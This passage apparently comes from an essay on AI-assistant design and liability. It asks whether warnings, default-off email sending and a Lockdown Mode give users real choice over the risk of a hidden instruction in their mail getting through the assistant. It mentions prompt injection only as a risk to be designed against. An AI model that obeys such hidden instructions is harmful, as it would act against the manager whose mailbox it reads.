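One way to judge a warning is to ask what a careful reader can do next. At Fernhill, the manager can leave sending off and still get a useful summary. Because sending is off by default, a manager who never reads the warning also gets the safe setting. Lockdown Mode gives users a real choice too, but they have to know it exists, turn it on and give up a lot. If the only choices are full access or no product, a provider that gives even an excellent warning is doing little more than asking people to accept its design.

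Many employees don't have even that choice. If the employer requires the manager to use the assistant, pressing "Connect mailbox" doesn't show that the manager accepted the risk. Fernhill and the employer made that decision, and they should bear the loss if a hidden instruction gets through.
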